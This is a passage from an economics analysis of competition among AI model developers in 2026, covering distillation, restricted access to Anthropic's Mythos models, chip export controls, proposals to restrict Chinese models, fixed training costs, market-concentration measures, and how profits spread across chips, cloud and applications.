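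A pilot had 11 players, some using Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A single Pro player had a small, noisy advantage, two or three had none, and six did worse than the Flash-Lite players. The experiment was tiny and used only one pair of models. It is also weak evidence about work such as programming, where a company's software doesn't stop working because another company used the same model.

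### Would every developer refuse to sell?

In theory, equally advanced developers might all keep their models private because they expect a price war. Suppose a developer must spend $10 million on a website, technical connections and a team to watch for misuse before it can sell a model. A lone seller earns $100 million at monopoly prices. If several developers sell, competition pushes prices down to running costs, and each loses its $10 million. The developers could all stay out without discussing it, because each knows that the others would follow if it started selling.

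This probably wouldn't last. The first developer to offer the service might earn $100 million before anyone responded, and the others would have to spend $10 million each to punish it. A simple version might cost much less than $10 million to launch, which makes going first even more tempting. The first seller may also keep customers after rivals arrive, since people don't compare every product carefully. ChatGPT kept its lead in users even when Claude was as good or better. Developers also can't rely on investors' money forever, and in other industries, if one company could offer a service at a profit, someone usually does.

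Developers have done the opposite. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell advanced models, and none of them left the market after the price cuts of 2026.

### Who can use Anthropic's Mythos models

Anthropic's Mythos models are the best-known case of a developer limiting access to its most capable systems. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and withheld it from the public because it was so good at finding unknown security flaws. Selected organisations could use it through Project Glasswing, which Anthropic later extended to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries.

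In June Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted partners and Fable 5 to everyone. WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Unveils Claude Fable 5 as a Mythos Class AI Model* (2026) reports that both use the same underlying model, but Fable sends risky requests down a more controlled route. This happens in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. Anthropic set the same price for both, at $10 for a million tokens of input and $50 for a million of output. Mythos Preview had cost more than twice as much.

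Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) describes the same split in September between Fable 5.1, which anyone could buy, and Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic limited to vetted partners in fields like cybersecurity and life sciences. The current version is available to vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists, who can apply through more formal trusted access programmes, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. OpenAI similarly gives unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models only to vetted researchers and partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

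Anthropic charged no more for Mythos 5 than for Fable 5, sold nearly all of Mythos 5's abilities to the public, and gave safety as its reason for holding back the rest. This is quite different from hoarding a model for profit, but the restriction may still protect part of Anthropic's lead, because rivals can't distil answers that Fable 5 refuses to give. They can distil its other answers, and US agencies say that Moonshot did so within weeks of Fable 5's release.

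Customers gave up some privacy in exchange for the wider access. Anthropic keeps traffic from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, even for companies whose earlier agreements let them use Claude with no retention. Stored traffic can help a developer find patterns that no single request would reveal, but storing it is a drawback for a bank or law firm with confidential documents.

Gertz and Kilcrease point out that outsiders can't examine a fully private model, and that its developer may spend less on safeguards because it doesn't expect to release the model. If the model later leaks, the missing safeguards put everyone at risk. But fewer people can misuse a model that only one company has. Gertz and Kilcrease recommend that the US government require companies to report certain severe risks from internal models.

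### Trade secrets, contracts and copyright

US law protects information as a trade secret if it is valuable because others don't know it and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Closed weights and unpublished training methods fit this description well. Trade-secret law punishes theft and breaches of confidence, so it can help against a departing employee who copies files. But it allows rivals to make the same discovery independently or to work it out from a product they obtained lawfully, so it doesn't protect a lead when several teams are close to the same idea.

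A model's answers are harder to protect because the developer sells them. Its hidden reasoning is more likely to qualify as a trade secret because the developer tries to conceal it, but it is uncertain whether extracting that reasoning with clever questions counts as theft.

A developer also might not be able to claim copyright in a model's parameters or answers, because the US Copyright Office requires a human author. An automated training process sets the parameters, and the model generates the answers.

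The remaining legal protection is contract. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all forbid customers to use their models' outputs to train competing models. *How to catch a distilled model*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, notes that no law specifically forbids this. A contract binds only those who agree to it, so a company can train on Claude's answers that it finds on a public website without breaking Anthropic's terms. A customer who opens thousands of accounts under false names to gather training data does break them, but if that customer is a developer in China, suing is slow and Anthropic may be unable to collect a judgment.

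### Chip controls

Governments can restrict rivals in ways that private contracts can't. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, which limits how much Chinese developers can train and how many customers they can serve. Anthropic argues that these restrictions also limit distillation, because collecting another model's answers and training on them at a large scale requires advanced chips.

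Chinese developers could get round the controls by renting Nvidia chips in other countries instead of importing them. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes a US rule that has restricted this since November 19 by requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses access to these overseas chips entirely.

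Slower releases would lengthen the average catch-up lag. Suppose Moonshot is four months behind the leader on the day it releases a model and falls another month behind every month until its next release. Its average lag is seven months if it releases a model every six months, and ten months if it releases one every twelve. The leader would gain less than these three extra months if other followers kept to their old schedule.

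Another limit of chip controls is that they protect American developers only from foreign ones. Anthropic and OpenAI still compete with each other for the customers who pay most, and several American companies would still undercut one another's prices even if the controls kept out all Chinese competition.

The controls reduce chip makers' sales and may also hurt the United States. Gertz and Kilcrease warn that if the United States withholds too much technology, other countries may build on Chinese hardware, much as many bought their 5G networks from Huawei. Radar Digital reported in October that Huawei's share of China's AI chip market had risen to 28 percent, while Nvidia's had fallen to 34 percent. US controls probably contributed to this shift, but Chinese efforts to promote local chips may have too.

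### Proposals to restrict Chinese models

Moonshot's launch of Kimi K3 in July 2026 started an argument in Washington about whether Americans should be able to use Chinese models. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) recounts that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to sanction Chinese developers that had built models on "theft". Bessent said the government was finding the watermarks of American models in many Chinese ones. The next day, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said Moonshot had built a sophisticated platform to copy Anthropic's Fable while avoiding detection.

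Some people want to ban Chinese models from American infrastructure. Gertz and Kilcrease favour limits only where an assessment of the risks justifies them. In November the Republican chairs of two House committees recommended keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. They also warned that removing the models would take years once companies depended on them (The Record, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*).

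A broad ban would let American developers charge more by removing some of the cheapest substitutes for their models. Most of that gain would come from American customers, whose foreign competitors could keep using the cheaper models.

Companies that use Chinese models object for much the same reason. The House chairs named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the programming tool Cursor as companies that had adopted them, and themselves acknowledged that the models are cheap, easy to customise and work well. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said American companies should "absolutely" use Chinese models that cost less than American ones. The investor Bill Gurley argued in the *Washington Post* that requiring licences for open models goes against the free-market principles behind American innovation. Software engineers who rely on the models warn that restrictions would make their work more expensive.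 Huang has an interest in the outcome, since cheap models increase demand for chips, but the American developers that would gain from a ban have at least as much at stake.

Open weights also weaken part of the security case for a ban. A company can run a downloaded model on its own servers without sending any data to China. The model could still have hidden flaws, which matter more in a power station than in a restaurant app. A ban would be hard to enforce because people can retrain a downloaded model and distribute it under another name.

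Some opponents of restrictions go further and say that Chinese developers have done nothing improper with American intellectual property, which is hard to reconcile with the networks of false accounts Anthropic describes. Fedasiuk agrees that there was large-scale fraud, but thinks the government should sanction the companies responsible rather than restrict distillation itself. A ban would be unenforceable, since any customer can turn a model's answers into training data. If it did work, it would protect two or three leading developers at the expense of all the others.

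Fedasiuk also expects stopping the fraud to slow Chinese developers but not halt them, because they do serious research of their own. R1's efficiency, for example, came mainly from a change in reinforcement learning. If that is right, sanctions might give American developers some time but wouldn't remove their competitors.

Gertz and Kilcrease suggest that the United States should also support safe open-weight models of its own, so that it doesn't leave that market to China. This would make American companies less dependent on Chinese suppliers, but good American open-weight models would hold down the leading developers' prices just as Chinese ones do.

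## Large fixed costs and the number of developers that can survive

Even a rival that knows the leader's methods and faces no legal obstacles has to pay for a model before it can sell anything. This is a fixed cost, which means it is the same whether the developer serves a thousand customers or a hundred million. The more a developer sells, the less of this cost each sale has to cover:

*average cost = fixed cost ÷ quantity + cost per use*

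Suppose two developers each spend $1 billion on equally good models that cost $2 a task to run. One sells a billion tasks over its model's life and the other sells 100 million. The large developer's average cost is $3 a task, and the small one's is $12. At a price of $5, the large developer makes $2 billion and the small one loses $700 million. The small developer would have to sell about 333 million tasks to break even.

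It won't leave the market straight away, because each task still brings in $3 more than it costs to run. The trouble comes when it has to pay for its next model. The number of developers selling today can therefore be higher than the number that will survive, which is limited by

*number of developers ≤ total margin from sales ÷ cost of a model*

If all customers together provide $4 billion in margins and a model costs $1 billion, at most four developers can cover their costs. If the cost rises to $2.4 billion and the margins don't grow, only one can. If the margins also triple, to $12 billion, five can.

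### Korinek and Vipra's case for concentration

In *Concentrating intelligence*, the economists Korinek and Vipra (2025) argue that large fixed costs could push AI towards natural monopoly, where one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than several. They also point to economies of scope. The same model can edit text, plan holidays and check code, and adapting it to a new use costs far less than building it, so its developer can spread the fixed cost over many industries.

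A new competitor also has trouble getting computing power, data and researchers. Computing power is the biggest expense. Good public text is running out, which helps companies with private data, such as Google with YouTube. Researchers prefer to work where there are plenty of chips and other good researchers, so a newcomer has to pay them more.

Korinek and Vipra worry most that the market could tip, meaning that one firm or a few would take nearly all of it. Many online platforms went through years of competition and heavy losses before a few survivors started earning monopoly profits. Scale and customers' habits could have the same effect in AI, although Korinek and Vipra, like Garicano and Saa-Requejo, think network effects are much weaker in AI than on online platforms.

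They also worry about vertical integration, where one company owns several layers of the industry. A cloud company with its own model could refuse to sell computing time to rival developers, or build its model into office software that people already use. But integration can also lower prices, because a combined company adds only one profit margin to the final price, while two separate companies each add their own. Corrigan (2025), in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, is more pessimistic and expects large technology companies to use their control of computing, data and distribution to decide which companies succeed.

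Much of Korinek and Vipra's evidence is now old. Their November 2024 working paper reports that at the end of 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft, which both sold OpenAI's models, together received 69 percent of spending on generative AI. By the time the paper came out, 16 developers had models that surpassed the original GPT-4. The top four models were so close that users preferred the first to the fourth only 58 percent of the time. OpenAI then charged $10 per million output tokens for GPT-4o, which the paper estimates was close to the cost of running the model. In September 2026, OpenAI charged $0.50 for the same number of output tokens from GPT-6 Luna.

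The leader has changed too. Anthropic ranked fourth in the 2024 paper, but in June 2026 it received 61 percent of spending on Vercel's gateway. The market doesn't seem to have tipped to OpenAI, at least among the software developers who use Vercel.

Some developers have dropped out. Microsoft hired most of the startup Inflection's staff in 2024, and Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, as Google did with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra think rising costs played an important part in all three. Yet Elon Musk's xAI reached the top three within 17 months of its founding, so a newcomer could still catch up if it had enough money.

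### Why a bigger market may not have room for more developers

More customers should make room for more developers. If total margins double from $4 billion to $8 billion and developing a model still costs $1 billion, the market can support eight developers instead of four.

The economist John Sutton explained in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) why a larger market may not support more firms when firms can improve quality through fixed spending. A salt producer gains little from making better salt, so a bigger salt market attracts more producers. An AI developer that spends more on research gets a better model, which it can sell to every customer without paying for the research again. That research is worth more when there are more customers, so developers raise their budgets as the market grows. If each developer's budget rises to $2 billion, a market with $8 billion in total margins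 can support only four developers.

Sutton's argument depends on customers moving to the better product. Many AI customers do, as the rapid decline in use of older models on OpenRouter shows. The argument is weaker where customers want different things. A translation company, for example, gains little from a model that is better at mathematics.

AI developers' spending has risen roughly in line with their sales. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an Epoch AI data note, Josh You finds that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year, slightly slower than its revenue, and OpenAI's is growing threefold, about as fast as its revenue. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Sutton's theory predicts this pattern, but the pattern isn't a clean test of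 the theory because some of the money pays for running models for customers, and that part would rise with sales in any case.

### The rising cost of the frontier and the falling cost of catching up

Training a frontier model costs about 2.4 times as much each year, by Epoch AI's estimate, but training a model as good as an older one keeps getting cheaper. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given capability about sixfold a year.

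They used 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale, and assumed that

*capability = k × log(training compute) + b*

Here *k* measures how much additional computing power helps, and *b* measures how good the training methods are. The estimates of *k* come from comparing models within three generations of Meta's Llama family. The models in each generation used the same methods and data but different amounts of computing power. The average *k* was 0.168. Among frontier models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. A year's improvement therefore lets a developer get the same capability with about one-sixth of the computing power, since *e^(0.297/0.168)* is about 6.

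The estimate is very uncertain because the savings calculated from the three Llama generations range from fourfold to twentyfold. Including statistical error, the range runs from no saving to fiftyfold. Ho and colleagues also assume that better methods save the same proportion of computing power at every scale, but Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many methods help more in larger training runs. A follower with far fewer chips would then save less than the leader.

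Suppose a capability takes $1 billion of computing power today. At the sixfold rate, a follower could reach it a year from now for about $170 million if hardware prices didn't change. Hardware also improves, by about 1.3-fold a year according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which would bring the cost down to about $130 million. By then, the leader would be spending $2.4 billion on its newest model.

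An older report from CNAS, the think tank that published Gertz and Kilcrease's paper, predicted that these trends would leave a few developers at the frontier while older capabilities spread quickly. It forecast that the cost of a given capability would fall by a factor of about 1,000 in five years. At Ho and colleagues' rate, with the same hardware improvement, it would fall by a factor of nearly 30,000.

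### Does the saving help if customers want the newest model?

A follower benefits from its saving only if some customers don't insist on the newest model. Most don't, and Zhang and colleagues' formula gives a rough estimate of how many would accept an older capability. The table compares a follower's costs and sales with those of a leader that has just released a new model, assuming equal prices and no improvement in hardware.

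| Follower's lag | Follower's training cost | Leader's training cost | Follower's cost relative to leader's | Follower's sales relative to leader's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | $550 million | $1.3 billion | 41% | 39% |
| 8 months | $300 million | $1.8 billion | 17% | 15% |
| 12 months | $170 million | $2.4 billion | 7% | 6% |
| 24 months | $28 million | $5.8 billion | 0.5% | 0.4% |

The last two columns are nearly the same. On these estimates, being further behind reduces a developer's sales about as fast as it reduces its training costs. A follower can then survive if the leader is comfortably profitable, but not if the leader only breaks even.

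This near-tie could easily be a coincidence, since it depends on the uncertain sixfold figure. If efficiency improves only threefold a year, as an earlier estimate suggested, a follower one year behind pays 14 percent of the leader's cost for 6 percent of the leader's sales. If it improves twentyfold, the follower pays only 2 percent of the leader's cost. Real followers also charge less than leaders, which wins them customers but reduces their margins. Distillation can lower their costs further, but salaries don't fall sixfold a year.

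Some customers don't need the newest model. If a model as capable as the newest ones were two years ago is good enough for translation, a developer could train one for $28 million, which many companies can afford. Fixed costs therefore limit the number of developers much more at the frontier than below it.

### How much computing power the Claude models took

In December 2026 Anthropic revealed that it had trained its models with less computing power than outsiders had thought. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year took under 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that had advanced the frontier. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish credited many recent gains to better algorithms rather than just more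 computing power.

Training a model with 10²⁶ operations might cost roughly $140 million, at $2 per chip-hour. One of Nvidia's H100 chips can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If training achieves 40 percent of that speed, it takes about 69 million chip-hours. The 350,000 H100s that Meta planned to own by the end of 2024 could do it in about eight days.

That is close to the $130 million that Epoch AI estimated for the computing used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023. If costs had grown 2.4-fold a year since then, a frontier model would have cost about $1.8 billion in 2026. Most Claude models apparently cost far less, so the trend in training costs may overstate how much a developer must spend to compete.

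The most capable models may be exceptions. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong discussion, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Mythos and Fable used more than 10²⁶ operations, which he notes the word "most" would allow. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* also warns that the usual way of counting a model's operations often misses distillation and the production of artificial training data. If Anthropic trained a cheap model partly on the outputs of an expensive one, the cheap model's total would understate the computation needed to build it.

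If the final training run costs only $140 million, it can't be keeping most large companies out. Anthropic spent about 70 times that on computing and infrastructure in a single quarter. Much of that spending must go to serving customers and running experiments to find efficient methods. McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors. If so, a rival without its methods would need more computing power to build an equally good model. But departing staff take methods with them, so this advantage may not last as long as one based on owning more chips.

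Scale still matters for finding the next method. McCandlish calls computing power an important foundation of AI research, and Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record size for an AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Anthropic's disclosure therefore weakens the case that training costs alone will leave only a few developers, but it is much weaker evidence about the cost of the research behind each model.

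### Why measures of concentration disagree

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. Four firms with 25 percent each score 4 × 25², or 2,500. One firm with 70 percent and three with 10 percent each score 5,200, because squaring gives large firms extra weight. A monopoly scores 10,000. US competition authorities consider a market with a score above 1,800 highly concentrated.

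Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated or collected scores for several parts of the industry. The last column shows 10,000 divided by each score, which is the number of equal-sized competitors that would produce that score.

| Measure | Index | Equal-sized competitors |
|---|---|---|
| Developers, by number of frontier models released in 2025 | about 490 | 20 |
| Developers, by tokens on OpenRouter in July 2026 | 1,149 | 9 |
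| Cloud companies in 2025 | 1,410 | 7 |
| Countries, by number of frontier models released in January to July 2026 | 5,539 | 2 |

The lowest score comes from counting models, which gives a model that hardly anyone uses the same weight as the most popular one. The score for countries is much higher because it treats all American developers as one competitor and all Chinese developers as another. It also rests on only 23 models. Of the 164 models counted in 2025, Chinese developers released 48 percent and American developers 41 percent, which gives a score of about 4,000. Even that score is a poor guide to prices, since OpenAI and Anthropic compete with each other despite being in the same country.

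Cloud computing is moderately concentrated, with the three largest companies holding 63 percent of the market. This figure is based on revenue, a proxy for computing capacity, so it can omit chips that companies keep for their own use.

The score based on OpenRouter's tokens gives a lot of weight to cheap models. A score based on spending through Vercel's gateway would be at least 3,721, more than twice the threshold for high concentration, because Anthropic's 61 percent share alone contributes 61². Vercel's customers are mostly software developers, so the whole market is probably less concentrated than that.

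Measured concentration also depends on which firms are counted as one competitor. At the end of 2023, OpenAI received 39 percent of spending and Microsoft 30 percent. They add 2,421 points to the concentration index as separate sellers, but 4,761 if they are treated as one supplier with 69 percent because both relied on OpenAI's models.

Akimitsu concludes that AI models are the least concentrated part of the supply chain and some chip-making steps are far more concentrated. The comparison with chips is convincing because a single company makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. The claim that the model market is fragmented is weaker because it depends on counting tokens and releases instead of money.

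### Could learning from users tip the market?

A feedback loop helped Google win in search because more users led to better results, which attracted more users. The same kind of loop could lead one developer to dominate the market for AI models.

In *Who will provide AI to the world?* (2023), Hopkins, Ilyas and colleagues set out two conditions for user data to give a developer an advantage. The model has to learn from its users, and it has to improve quickly enough for people to notice and choose it over its rivals. They thought developers hadn't met these conditions, partly because products like ChatGPT changed only every few weeks. Developers now release new models often, but a new model can also benefit from better methods and more computing power, so its success doesn't show that user data was the cause.

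More data can also help a follower more than the leader. Korinek and Vipra cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that this can happen if each additional piece of data helps much less than the one before. Suppose a model improves by one point whenever its developer's data grows tenfold. The leader has 100 million useful conversations and the follower has 10 million, so the leader is one point ahead. If each collects another 10 million, the leader gains only 0.04 points and the follower gains 0.3, which narrows the gap to 0.74.

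The leader would normally collect more new data than the follower, though. Suppose it has ten times as many users and collects 100 million new conversations while the follower collects 10 million. Both double their data, and the gap stays at one point. The gap grows only if the leader increases its data by a larger proportion than the follower, or if the benefits of more data diminish more slowly than in this example.

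Korinek and Vipra don't think user data is the main source of improvement in AI models. That view fits the history of ChatGPT, whose huge number of users didn't stop Claude from matching or beating it in quality. Garicano and Saa-Requejo accept that coding may be different. A coding tool can record whether a program passed its tests and whether the programmer kept the changes, which is much clearer feedback than an ordinary conversation provides. Coding customers also spend heavily and switch quickly to better models, so even a small improvement from this data could be worth a lot.

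## Profits in chips, cloud and applications, and why some firms give models away

When competition cuts what a model developer earns, users don't necessarily get the savings. Suppose a law firm pays $100 to have an AI application review a contract. The application company pays $40 of that to a model developer, which pays $10 to a cloud company for computing. Competition among developers then pushes the price of the model down to $12.

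If several applications are equally good, their makers compete too, and the price of a review falls to $72, so the law firm gets the whole $28 saving. If only one application works with the firm's document system, its maker can keep charging $100 and take the $28 as profit. If chips are scarce, the cloud company may be able to raise its charge from $10 to $38. The model then costs $40 again, and neither the application company nor the law firm gains anything.

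Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, point out that a few companies dominate several layers of the industry. Nvidia does so in advanced chips, for example, and the owners of phone operating systems and office software control how applications reach users. They analyse a monopoly AI supplier that charges other businesses in two ways. A usage fee makes each sale more expensive for those businesses. An access fee is the same however much a business sells, so it limits how many can survive:

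*number of businesses = customers' spending × share left after running costs ÷ (other fixed costs + access fee)*

Suppose customers spend $1 billion on one type of AI product, sellers keep 20 cents of each dollar after running costs, and each seller has $10 million of fixed costs. The market supports 20 sellers. If the AI supplier charges each seller a $10 million access fee, the market supports only 10, and the supplier collects $100 million. If a government caps one kind of fee, the supplier can raise another. In a country that imports its AI, the fees also go abroad, so workers displaced by AI may lose wages without getting much cheaper goods. Model developers competed too hard in 2026 for this example to describe them, but a company that controls chips or distribution could charge this way.

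### Assets that are harder to copy than a model

In 2024 Azoulay and colleagues predicted that knowledge of how to build models would spread, but that a few large companies would still control the market. They expected those companies to keep tight control of complementary assets. Newcomers would mostly build applications on the large companies' models, much as developers build apps for Apple's and Google's phones.

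They describe six of these assets: computing power, the systems that deliver a model to its users, safety procedures, benchmarks, private training data, and user feedback that improves the model. Regulation could make some of them more valuable. If courts require developers to license copyrighted text, only rich companies may be able to afford enough of it. Strict safety rules could also favour companies that already have large safety teams, much as Europe's privacy law increased concentration among providers of web services.

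The main evidence Azoulay and colleagues offer is the leak of Meta's Llama model in early 2023. About a week after Meta began taking applications for access to the model, someone posted a copy, including the weights, on the forum 4chan. Within a month, researchers had built a family of new models on it, and by the end of the year, 30 percent of new language models from startups and academic groups descended from Llama. Yet customers kept adopting the closed models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Azoulay and colleagues compare this to the market for synthetic insulin, which Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk still dominate more than two decades after patents on their formulations expired.

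Gans agrees that complementary assets matter but doubts that anyone can tell in advance which ones. In the 1990s, many people, including Gans, expected the telephone companies to dominate the internet economy because they owned the lines into people's homes. By the time regulators managed to open up those lines, the big winner was Google, which hadn't existed when people started worrying about the telephone companies. Google won by solving the internet's biggest problem, which was finding things, and Gans doesn't know what AI's biggest problem is. Azoulay and colleagues similarly say that the decisive assets may not have appeared yet and that new companies could end up controlling them.

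### How the prediction has fared

By late 2026 a few developers led the market, as Azoulay and colleagues expected, but two of them, Anthropic and OpenAI, were fairly young companies that had not started out with a search engine, a social network or a cloud business. Patience (2026) reports in *Edition 15* of an industry newsletter that Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter, up 45 percent from the second, and that OpenAI's revenue was running at close to $50 billion a year.

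Owning the assets on the list was clearly not enough to reach the frontier. Meta had a huge number of users, plenty of private data and hundreds of thousands of Nvidia's best chips, yet Patience counts Muse Wonder, released in October 2026, as its first frontier model. Garicano and Saa-Requejo had noted in May that Meta and xAI were finding it hard to keep up despite almost unlimited resources.

Companies that lacked the assets could also rent them or find a partner that had them. Amazon and Alphabet own stakes in Anthropic, and Amazon and Microsoft own stakes in OpenAI. Several of these investors also rent computing power to the developers. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about 59 cents on computing and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue in the third quarter. The older companies earn a lot from the newcomers, even though they didn't keep them out of the model business.

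How wrong the prediction was depends on who counted as an incumbent in 2024. Azoulay and colleagues sometimes use the term for giants such as Google, Microsoft and Meta, and sometimes also include OpenAI, which already led the market. If OpenAI counts, they were right about concentration, and only Anthropic's rise is much of a surprise. If it doesn't, they were wrong that newcomers would be confined to applications.

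Distribution may still help the large technology companies. In October Google launched an agent that chooses between its own Gemini models and Anthropic's Claude for each job, based on quality and cost. Patience argues that whoever chooses the model for a customer owns the relationship with them. Google can then earn money from the agent even when it uses Claude, and Anthropic has to win over Google as well as the user.

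### Scarce chips

Garicano and Saa-Requejo expect much of the profit to go to the companies that make chips. The bottleneck in early 2026 was N3, one of TSMC's most advanced manufacturing processes. AI chips used 9 percent of N3 output in 2025, and an analysis they cite projected 60 percent for 2026 and 90 percent for 2027. Even the rental price of Nvidia's older chips was rising. Nvidia and the large cloud companies have multiyear contracts with TSMC and the three main memory makers, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, so a newcomer with a good chip design would struggle to get it manufactured.

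TSMC and Nvidia are rationing their products during the shortage instead of raising prices until demand falls to match supply. Garicano and Saa-Requejo think the companies are giving up money now so that the market grows and they earn more later.

When chips sell for less than they are worth, part of the profit from scarcity goes to the buyers who can get them. If a cloud company has a contract to buy chips from Nvidia at $30,000 each, and each would fetch $50,000 in open bidding, the cloud company gains $20,000 per chip while Nvidia earns only its usual margin.

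Nvidia's revenue still rose to $82 billion in the three months to April 2026, from $44 billion a year earlier. But high profits encourage customers to look for alternatives. Microsoft plans to start using Maia 300, a new chip of its own design, in 2027, and says the chip will produce 40 percent more tokens per megawatt than leading systems.

Renting out scarce chips can be risky too. CoreWeave, a cloud company that has borrowed heavily to expand, saw its shares fall 15.5 percent on October 14 when investors began to expect higher interest rates. Yields on some of its bonds rose above 15 percent. A company borrowing at such rates may pay its lenders much of what it earns from the shortage.

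### Reorganising work

Garicano and Saa-Requejo think the chip shortage matters most in the short run. In the long run, if developers keep competing, they expect a large part of the gains to go to organisations that work out how to use AI. They argue that a lack of intelligence rarely holds an organisation back. A tax authority, for example, could use existing models to compare declarations and flag suspected fraud. But it must also justify every decision in law and deal with appeals, and a slightly better model helps little with those tasks.

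Garicano and Saa-Requejo give American hospital records as a historical example. From 2009 the United States spent $27 billion on digitising them. More than a decade later, doctors spent about half their day on the records and a quarter with patients. The computers worked, but nobody had redesigned the job around them. Garicano and Saa-Requejo also cite Stanford's AI Index for 2026, which found that AI agents were still used for less than 10% of activity in almost every business function.

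An organisation that does this well can keep the gains only while its rivals can't do the same. Suppose an accounting firm reorganises its work and cuts the cost of an audit from $10,000 to $6,000. It can go on charging about $10,000 and keep the $4,000. Once other firms copy the new way of working, competition pushes the price towards $6,000 and the clients get the saving. Model developers have the same lead-time problem, though copying a reorganised firm probably takes longer than matching a model.

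More capable agents may take over much of the reorganising. An agent could study how a tax office handles a case, write software to connect its databases, test a new procedure on old files and draft the legal reasons for each decision. It would have more trouble with the other obstacles Garicano and Saa-Requejo list. Someone with authority has to approve the change, and staff who expect to lose from it may resist. A new company can avoid some of this by building its work around agents from the start, because it has no existing departments to win over.

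Adoption can also be fast where the work suits it, as the rapid growth of AI spending on customer service among Ramp's customers shows.

If agents make reorganising easy, organisations that are good at it lose their advantage, because their competitors can buy the same help. The gains then go to customers through lower prices, unless one developer's agent is so much better than the others that the developer can charge more for it. Garicano and Saa-Requejo doubt that developers will gain such an advantage in fields like machine-tool manufacturing, where customers keep control of their data.

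### What share prices did after DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

Taboga compared share prices around the releases of two strong Chinese models, DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, when investors had to guess quickly who would lose. For R1, released on January 20, 2025, the comparison uses the change between the closes on January 24 and January 27, because prices moved mainly a week after the release. For K3, released on July 16, 2026, it uses the change between the closes on July 15 and July 17.

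| | DeepSeek R1 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| SOX semiconductor index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | no figure | −17.1% |
| Zhipu | no figure | −35.1% |

The US market as a whole fell by almost the same amount both times, but different companies took the biggest losses. After R1, Nvidia did. DeepSeek had reported spending about $5.6 million on computing to train the underlying model and $294,000 on the reinforcement learning that produced R1, compared with outside estimates of $79 million for GPT-4. DeepSeek's figures leave out earlier research, and some analysts doubted them, but if frontier models were that cheap to build, the world might need far fewer chips.

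K3 cost nearly as much to use as the leading American models, so it gave investors no such reason to worry about chips. It was mainly bad news for developers selling something similar, such as Zhipu, which had made the best open-weight model before K3, and MiniMax, which had the only open one that could take in both images and video. Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi also develop open-weight models, but their shares fell by less than 2 percent or rose. These companies have other businesses in which a cheap, good model is useful, whoever makes it.

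Taboga presents these as raw price changes and doesn't estimate how much of them the models caused. Companies were reporting earnings in both periods. In July 2026 investors were also revaluing chip companies generally, and fighting between the United States and Iran had flared up again. These events could have made the falls larger or smaller, so the figures aren't upper limits on the models' effects. The dates are also partly arbitrary, and choosing them after seeing when prices moved makes a connection look stronger than it is.

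The comparison also warrants caution because the R1 period covers one trading day and the K3 period covers two. It has no figures for Zhipu and MiniMax in January 2025, so it can't show that R1 would have hurt them less than K3 did. For Anthropic and OpenAI, which had no listed shares, Taboga used futures traded on cryptocurrency exchanges. These fell 1.8 and 5.0 percent around K3's release, but such markets are small and unreliable. Still, a 35 percent fall in Zhipu's shares is hard to attribute to general market news.

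Investors' fears for Nvidia haven't come true so far, because AI use has grown much faster than the chip time needed per task has fallen. OpenRouter's customers used 0.53 trillion tokens a week when R1 came out and 58 trillion a week in July 2026. If a new method cuts the chip time for a task to a tenth but customers run twenty times as many tasks, they need twice as many chips. Economists call this the Jevons paradox.

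K3's launch also showed that a good model earns little for its developer without enough chips to run it. Moonshot had to turn away new subscribers, and once it published the weights, other companies with spare capacity could sell access to the model and keep the profit.

### Why a firm gives a model away

A firm that spends heavily on a model and then publishes the weights may hope to earn the money back on something else. The most common reason for publishing them is to lower the price of something customers need alongside the firm's own product.

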